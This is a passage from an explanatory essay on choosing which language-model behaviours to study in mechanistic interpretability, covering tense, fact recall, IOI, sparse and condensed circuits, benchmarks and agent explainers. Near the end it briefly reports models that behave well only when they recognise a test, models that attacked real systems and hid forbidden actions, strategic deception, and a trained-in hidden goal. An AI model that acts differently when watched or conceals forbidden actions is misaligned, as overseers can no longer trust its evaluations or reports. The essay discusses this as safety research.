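    return "was" if events_are_past(text) else "is"
```

All the difficulty is in the function `events_are_past`. The strongest simple rule is to repeat the tense of the latest verb. This works through long stretches of a novel or a manual, but it fails when a character starts to speak or a history book states a general truth. Dates, words such as "still", and whether the subject is alive each correct some of the failures, but none of them corrects most. This fits the gradual curve in *an introduction to language model interpretability*, and no model is obviously the smallest one capable of the behaviour.

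Tense nevertheless has a tidy structure inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that a linear classifier could identify a sentence's tense from either model's activations almost perfectly. In Qwen's activations, past, present and future formed three separate clusters. In Llama's, the direction that separates past from future was almost at right angles to one for aspect, which concerns whether an action is complete or in progress.

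Klerings and colleagues also used the directions to control the output. When they added the direction for a chosen tense at every step of an open-ended sentence, Llama wrote in that tense 94% of the time and Qwen 96%. When the prompt contained examples to imitate, the best result was 73%. These are the highest scores from a search over layers and strengths, so a typical setting would do worse.

None of this explains how a model chooses a tense. The classifiers were given whole sentences, in which the verb usually shows the tense, and they scored above 90% even on the models' initial word vectors. Adding a direction overrides the model's choice without showing what led to it. To study that choice, a researcher could compare prompts that stop just before the verb and differ in one cue, such as "these days" and "in those days", and count the components that push the tense signal towards past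 or present. The shape of the curve suggests that many components would do so, each on different prompts.

So the choice of tense is a poor candidate, but the later step, in which the model turns a tense signal into the right verb form, is a reasonable one. Subject–verb agreement also has two steps, identifying the subject and using its number to choose the verb form. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, altered the signal for singular or plural in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Its verb forms were 91% correct before the change and up to 85% incorrect after it. This is strong evidence about how the model uses the subject's number, but it doesn't show how the model identifies the subject.

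*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) recommends subject-verb agreement for circuit research because it combines number, sentence structure and word forms. For a researcher who wants to study a single mechanism, this combination is a reason to split the behaviour into narrower parts first.

### Recalling a fact about a named person

Facts about people are common as a group, but each one is rare. By the count given earlier, "Princess Diana" appears less than once per ten million tokens of the Pile, and only some of those passages help in naming her sons.

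Recall can be written as a one-line program, `FACTS[person][relation]`, but all the complexity is in the table. Each fact is a small step on its own curve, and no rule connects Michael Jordan's sport with anyone else's. How large a model must be to recall a fact depends mainly on how common the fact is. In the biography experiments described earlier, a model with 70 million parameters learned invented facts once they appeared often enough.

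The strongest competing rule is to guess from the name, and Nanda describes how this can mislead researchers. GPT-2 completes a statement about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux with "French". Researchers could mistake this for recall when the model may have learned only that French-sounding names like hers go with the word "French", and nothing else about her.

A high score on such questions can therefore mean very little. Suppose a model gets 90% of mother-tongue questions right, and a rule that looks only at the spelling of the name gets 85%. In that case, as few as 5% of the questions may require any recall. Two controls help:

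- Use invented names that sound French. If the model still answers "French", it is using the sound of the name.
- Use people whose names point to the wrong answer. Leonardo DiCaprio's surname suggests Italian, but his mother tongue is English.

Sport is a safer relation than language, because a person's sport is hard to guess from most names. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it predicted "basketball" with 65% confidence. They found two main paths. One ran from "plays" and "sport" and made the names of sports in general more likely. The other ran from the name, through features related to basketball, and favoured basketball over football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the answer but affected the other path much less.

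At this level the explanation is short and convincing, but the lookup itself is much messier. The features active on the name included some for "Michael", one for the full name, some for other celebrities, and some that also respond to unrelated ideas. One of them responded more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

The way a model reads out a recalled fact is easier to explain than the criteria suggested. In tests by Merullo, Smith and colleagues, one linear formula often worked for a whole relation if its facts were frequent in training, even though separate facts needn't have any common structure. A researcher who wants to study recall should therefore choose a relation whose facts are frequent in training and whose answers can't be guessed from the names, and try to explain the readout rather than the stored facts, which are a poor target.

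### The comparison

The scores below are this reference's own judgements. Each behaviour has three scores from 0 (poor) to 2 (good), for importance, a short algorithm that clearly beats its rivals, and a single mechanism, in that order. Adding them up would be a mistake, because even high importance can't make up for the lack of an algorithm. The frequencies are rough, and the one for "is" and "was" is based on words instead of tokens.

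| Behaviour | Frequency per million | Short algorithm | Strongest competing rule | Smallest model in these studies | Likely mechanisms | Scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 17,000–43,000, for rare pairs | Yes | General word-pair statistics | Two layers, 50 million parameters | One | 2, 2, 2 | The best place to start |
| Three-letter acronym | Below 20–500, the range for all lengths | Yes | Memory of known acronyms | GPT-2 small | Two or three | 1, 2, 1 | Good, if the definition fixes the tokens |
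| "Is" or "was" | About 20,000 | No | Repeat the latest tense | No clear minimum; studied at 7 billion | Many | 2, 0, 0 | Study how the model applies a tense, not how it picks one |
| Fact about a person | Below 0.1 for most single facts | No, a table | Guess from the name | 70 million, for frequent invented facts | Several | 1, 0, 0 | Study how the model reads out one frequent relation |
| IOI | No reliable count | Yes | Name the person not mentioned last | GPT-2 small | One set of heads; name order unsettled | 1, 2, 1 | Good, if only the giver's name repeats |
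| Subject–verb agreement | No count, but common | Only with the grammar supplied | Agree with the latest noun | GPT-2 small | One or more | 2, 1, 1 | Separate finding the subject from using its number |
| Addition | No count | Yes, but partial answers also pay | Separate rules for size and last digit | GPT-J, 6 billion | Several, partly coordinated | 1, 1, 1 | Start with the last digit |

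## Weighing ease of study against what the explanation is for

Induction, acronyms and IOI did well in the comparison, but hardly anyone needs an explanation of them for its own sake. The criteria help estimate how likely a researcher is to explain a behaviour successfully. They don't cover how much the explanation would be worth, or whether success on such behaviours is evidence about anything else a model does.

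### The streetlight objection

The IOI team called their own project "streetlight interpretability", because researchers can study only the behaviours they already know about, and among those they pick the ones they expect to be able to explain. The team thought IOI was probably unrepresentative both of how hard interpretability is and of the behaviours people would want to understand. They also suspected that most behaviours consist of many correlations and heuristics spread over many components.

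The sceptics who debate Neel Nanda in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* go further. They argue that researchers could explain most of a model's performance without explaining anything that makes the model capable. Suppose someone builds a substitute for the model that does only what the explanation describes. The share of performance it recovers is

$$\frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

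where the baseline is a crude predictor, such as one that knows only how common each word is.

In an invented example, the baseline has a loss of 7.0, a model the size of GPT-2 small has 3.2, last year's large model has 2.1 and this year's has 2.0. By this measure, the small model has 76% of the new model's performance, and last year's has 98%. An explanation that recovers 90% has a loss of 2.5, so it could leave out every improvement of the past year and a good deal more. The sceptics roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than about 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5.

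The advice to start with the smallest capable model makes this worse, because it selects behaviours that small models share with large ones. Nanda replied that most of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 probably comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from being slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers can study those places directly. To test this, the sceptics suggested taking a task on which a large model is far better than a small one, working out an explanation from the large model, adding it to the small one, and seeing whether the small model gets 80% of the way to the large one's score.

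The objection applies even to induction, the best candidate in the comparison. One sceptic guessed that replacing the induction heads with a program that does strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of the heads' reduction in loss, and another participant said this fitted their own experiments. Nanda pointed to many variants of induction that a strict program would miss, such as matching a longer run of earlier tokens. So a behaviour can be easy to explain even when the heads that produce it also do many other things on ordinary text.

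The same gap appears in IOI. The published circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference in its first test. A Redwood researcher later tested it more strictly by replacing activations with ones from other prompts that the explanation treated as equivalent. The circuit then kept 50% when MLP layers could carry any information along its paths, and 22% when the test preserved only direct connections between heads.

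### What work on easy behaviours produced

The IOI team defended studying an easy behaviour in a real language model by arguing that it could still teach general lessons. The work would show whether the approach was hopeless at that scale, force them to develop methods, and reveal how such models work. Nanda added that the inside of a model might have been a complete mess, but induction heads and a neuron that responds to French text are evidence that it isn't. The people he was talking to agreed that models had more structure than a random network but thought researchers needed a much higher standard.

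The methods did spread, but mainly to other short, single-answer tasks. To trace the IOI circuit, the team developed path patching, a form of activation patching that measures one head's direct effect on another. Researchers have since automated much of the search for circuits, and this work also produced the tests that exposed the flaws in the IOI circuit. But in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues explain why their team changed direction and concede that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length in writing.

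Some of the general findings also held up, although one was discouraging. The backup heads in the IOI circuit turned out to be an example of self-repair, a wider phenomenon in which other parts of a model compensate for a part that a researcher removes. This compensation makes it hard to tell from the experiment what the removed part did, and the DeepMind team now lists self-repair among the reasons that complete reverse-engineering seems out of reach.

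The heads that lower the scores of names led to a better result. A later study tried to explain one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, on all kinds of text. It proposed that the head lowers the scores of words that are already in the text and that earlier parts of the model are predicting. Restricting the head to this kind of behaviour kept 77% of its effect on the loss, and a more specific account kept 30–40%. In the dialogue, Nanda called this the best explanation so far of a component's whole role, and a sceptic answered that 30–40% was not a complete explanation. Both seem right. Studying an easy behaviour led researchers to a component worth studying on ordinary text, where the explanation was much less complete.

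The case for skills is the strongest. The DeepMind team argues that people trained in this kind of work are good at manipulating a model's internals, testing rival explanations, and finding out why a model did something odd. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, also worked on the IOI paper.

Small explanations have not steadily accumulated into an understanding of a whole model. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. They judged that the field still had a long way to go on most of its goals. The record supports using easy behaviours for training and for testing methods, but gives much less support to the hope that explaining enough of them will produce an understanding of a whole model.

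### Letting the model supply the behaviours

If the bias comes from people choosing, one remedy is to take the choice away from them. Michaud and colleagues sorted a model's predictions into groups by asking which parameters each prediction depends on. For every token, they calculated the gradient of the loss and scaled it to length one, giving a vector $\hat g_i$. They then scored each pair of tokens by the angle between their gradients:

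$$s_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(\hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j).$$

Two tokens get a similarity score of 1 if their gradients point the same way and 0.5 if their gradients are at right angles. The idea is that predictions made by the same mechanism should have gradients that involve the same parameters. A standard clustering method then divided 10,000 tokens into 400 groups.

In most groups, the examples all had the same predicted token, usually for a coherent reason. Some groups captured a more abstract rule, such as continuing a numerical sequence, where the answers were different numbers. Someone listing behaviours by hand might have thought of that one, but would be less likely to think of all the others. The size of a group also gives a first estimate of how often the model uses the skill.

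The method has its own selection effect, because Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 (a probability above 90%). That leaves out everything the model does with moderate confidence, including most choices between "is" and "was". The calculation is also computationally demanding. Even for the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters outside its embeddings, 10,000 gradients contain 190 billion numbers. The resulting groups are lists of examples, so a researcher still has to find out whether each group has a readable mechanism.

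Sparse autoencoders, like the transcoders described earlier, turn a model's activity into a small number of active features, which nobody has to specify in advance. The Google DeepMind team, which spent much of 2024 on them, found them useful for discovering things researchers weren't already looking for. For example, researchers have used them to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. The team thought that once researchers knew what they were looking for, a purpose-built dataset usually worked better.

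Automatic discovery therefore addresses half of the objection. It finds behaviours that nobody had thought of, but researchers restore the old bias if they then choose the tidiest groups to study. Picking groups at random and publishing the failures along with the successes would avoid this.

### Heuristics as the unit of study

A more radical response is to stop looking for behaviours with short algorithms. If models consist largely of heuristics, researchers could take any prediction, find the simple rules that were active, and show how they combined to produce the output. A model's choice between "is" and "was" would then be as good a subject as IOI. The explanation would still have to reproduce the prediction, include everything that matters, leave out what doesn't, and make sense to a person.

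The work on addition makes this attractive, because researchers could match most of the important neurons to rules. But it also shows the danger, since a list of rules would have hidden the clocks in Llama's layer 18.

A deeper problem is that anything can count as a bag of heuristics if the bag is big enough. A computer consists of logic gates that are each easy to understand, but a list of the gates explains almost nothing about the program the computer is running. The proposal needs limits to be testable. One suggestion is that each heuristic should depend on fewer than five earlier ones, and another is that it should pass on no more than about 30 bits of information. If researchers fixed such limits in advance and the explanations still worked, they would have discovered something about the model.

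Another test would be to explain 100 randomly chosen predictions, then 100 more, and count how many new rules the second batch needs. If it needs 80% as many as the first, there is no sign that the list of rules is nearly complete. If it needs 10%, a catalogue of heuristics might be feasible. The test could also measure how unrepresentative the easily studied behaviours are, which is now mostly a matter of opinion.

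In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Some researchers greeted this as a breakthrough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the debate in *I Can See Everything*, called it solid work that some people had overstated. He noted that the much lower figure often compared with the 90%, 1.7%, came from a different kind of measurement.

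If the estimate holds up, the parts of a large model are much easier to label than most people had thought. That would help anyone who studies heuristics, but a behaviour like choosing a tense would still be complicated, because hundreds of clearly labelled neurons can each contribute to it in a different way.

### Training models to have small circuits

The first two remedies leave the model unchanged. The loss-complexity curve suggests changing it, since different architectures make different solutions simple to implement. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part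 in dozens of unrelated computations.

The models were tested on 20 hand-made tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for each task was the smallest set of parts found that kept the loss down to 0.15, with every other part fixed at its average value over the training data. Circuits in sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

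The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records whether it was single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of them outside the circuit, and may do other things on other code. The sceptics' complaint about induction heads could apply here too, although 41 connections are few enough for a person to examine one by one.

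Gao and colleagues found a weakness in ordinary models by studying the circuit that an unusual model uses to close brackets. To detect whether a list is nested, the unusual model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one open bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to misclassify long nested lists as flat, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error.

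Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both. But the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

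Researchers have also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two at every layer. The results are preliminary. If bridges worked well, researchers could study the more readable sparse model in place of a model that people actually use.

The choice of behaviour still matters in a sparse model. The 20 tasks were designed to be simple and unambiguous. The team worked out three circuits by hand, each of which looked simple and took about a day. Nobody yet knows whether weight sparsity helps with a behaviour that has no short algorithm.

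The method in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) keeps the existing model and adjusts it for one behaviour at a time. It ranks the connections between the model's components, cuts the least important, and trains a small set of added weights until the reduced model reproduces the original's output. If accuracy on the behaviour falls by more than five percentage points, or predictions on other text get more than 5% worse on a standard measure, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

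Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The final circuits were smaller than those from the best method that doesn't change the weights in 30 of 32 cases, and 8.1 times smaller on average. The same search without training produced larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so the gain comes from training the model.

| Behaviour | Average reduction in circuit size |
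|---|---|
| Induction | 18.2 times |
| IOI | 17.7 times |
| Subject–verb agreement across a distracting noun | 5.1 times |
| Completing Python documentation | 2.7 times |

The behaviours that already looked best gained the most from condensation. This partly reflects when the process stopped, not only the behaviours' algorithms. For induction and IOI, it usually stopped at the limit on accuracy, while in other cases it stopped sooner, at the limit on general performance. Still, these figures should lower a researcher's hopes that condensation will rescue a poor candidate. Condensing one behaviour also did not simplify the other three, so each new behaviour needs its own training run.

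Some tests are possible only on small circuits. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, and a computer can try them all. Of the 19 circuits small enough for this, 11 contained nothing that Senthil Kumar could remove.

The explanation may describe the condensed model better than the original. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them from the published circuit, while a search in the unmodified model returned 61 heads. Senthil Kumar then swapped the signal that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to pass on. The answer flipped as the published algorithm predicts in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the original model. Condensation seems to have made the model follow the algorithm more closely. The two models still chose the same answer in a median of 96.5% of test cases across all the behaviours, so the condensed circuit is a good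 source of hypotheses about the original model, but researchers should test those hypotheses in the original.

### Choosing by practical use

The remaining alternative is to start from what somebody needs to know. The Google DeepMind team recommends choosing a "North Star", a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. The team advises trying the simplest methods first and turning to complicated ones only when those fail. It also welcomes exploratory work, but recommends spending about two weeks on it before looking for a task that can validate the findings.

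The main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than anything from sparse autoencoders.

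Awareness of being tested is a very poor choice by the criteria in the comparison. It can't be described by a short program or measured with a single-token answer, and no small model shows it. Frequency in the training text is little help either, because developers shape much of a model's conduct in later training that rewards whole responses. None of this mattered, because nobody needed a complete explanation. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda made a similar point about probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. He called them a "really boring technique" that works.

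A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms completely, but now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, the incident determines which behaviour to study, even if another would be easier.

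Practical targets can also mislead. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a badly chosen test but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a related criticism of keeping interpretability tools but judging them by a chosen downstream measure. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone can plan for the largest discoveries by aiming at practical targets, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for.

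That last argument is a better reason to follow curiosity than to choose easy behaviours. A researcher hoping for a discovery on that scale has little reason to study IOI again. The DeepMind team regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several. It doesn't ask researchers to stop such work, but wants them to judge it by what people can do with the results. Barez and colleagues likewise treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations within the field, which also include studying how models learn.

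A proxy task can also be a test of understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The bracket-closing prediction would also be such a test. The two approaches overlap whenever an explanation of a mechanism leads to a testable prediction.

The purpose of the explanation therefore changes how much weight each criterion should get. The following is one reasonable way to divide them:

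| Purpose | Sensible choice | Criteria to relax |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the methods | Induction or acronyms | Practical importance |
| Testing a new method | One behaviour with a well-established mechanism and one unfamiliar behaviour | Frequency in the training text |
| Estimating how much of a model people can understand | A random sample of predictions | Short algorithm, single mechanism |
| Explaining what a large model has that a small one lacks | A task with a wide gap between the two | Smallest capable model |
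| Investigating harmful conduct | The conduct itself, or the closest version in a model researchers can examine | Nearly all of them |

### Shared benchmarks

Researchers who develop methods have good reason to keep studying the same few behaviours, because results on different tasks are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark of four tasks with fixed datasets, private test questions and public leaderboards. They chose IOI and arithmetic because other researchers had studied them so much, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because hardly anyone had. One kind asks about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and the other about school science. In a footnote, they warn that studying the same tasks can lead to improvements that work only on a narrow range of inputs.

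GPT-2 small is almost useless for the less familiar tasks. It gets 92% on IOI but no more than 9% on any other task, while Llama-3.1 8B gets 92% on the colour questions and 93% on the easier science questions. Doing well on the whole benchmark therefore requires methods that work on larger models. The comparison also showed that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons for locating specific concepts, an unwelcome result that might not have emerged from separate studies.

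But the scoring builds in the convenience criteria from the early checklists. For circuits, it uses the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a matched prompt, so every task needs a definite answer and a prompt that changes it. Open-ended writing, or a decision that a model reaches over several pages, can't be scored this way. A leaderboard also gives people a reason to keep working on IOI, even if a new behaviour would teach them more.

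A well-known behaviour can be unsuitable for testing whether AI systems can explain circuits, because the systems might recall the published answer. Researchers left indirect object identification (IOI) out of one such test for this reason.

### AI agents and the cost of a poor choice

If explaining a behaviour takes months, choosing the wrong one wastes months. If AI agents can produce an explanation in an afternoon, researchers could try a hundred behaviours and keep whichever work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measures how close agents are to doing this. The agent starts with a circuit that someone has already located. For each component, it examines the activations, proposes a role, and designs and runs an experiment to test it. If the test fails, it tries another hypothesis.

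The study used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, so the correct explanations were available. With the best underlying model for each measure, the agent sorted 79% of components into the correct one of five categories and correctly described the overall task for 83% of circuits. Its detailed descriptions of the components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually began with reasonable hypotheses and went wrong later because of incomplete tests, failed code, or unresolved questions. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of ten components correctly.

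More capable models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The benchmark's setting is a more lasting limitation. Its circuits contained two components on average and every one had a short program behind it, so the agents never had to recognise that a behaviour has no short explanation.

A poor choice of behaviours matters when the agent can produce convincing but wrong explanations. Suppose an agent investigates 100 behaviours, of which 10 have a readable algorithm. If it finds the right explanation for 80% of those 10 and a convincing but wrong one for 20% of the other 90, the researcher gets 8 correct explanations and 18 false ones. If better selection criteria had raised the number of readable behaviours to 50, the same agent would produce 40 correct explanations and 10 false ones. Better testing would raise the share of correct explanations about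 as much. If the agent were fooled by only 2% of the unreadable behaviours, the original list would give 8 correct explanations and about 2 false ones.

Agents make it much less work to try a behaviour and give up on it, but they can also make a bad candidate look like a success. Researchers can measure this risk by including behaviours they already know have no short algorithm and counting how often the agent reports finding one.
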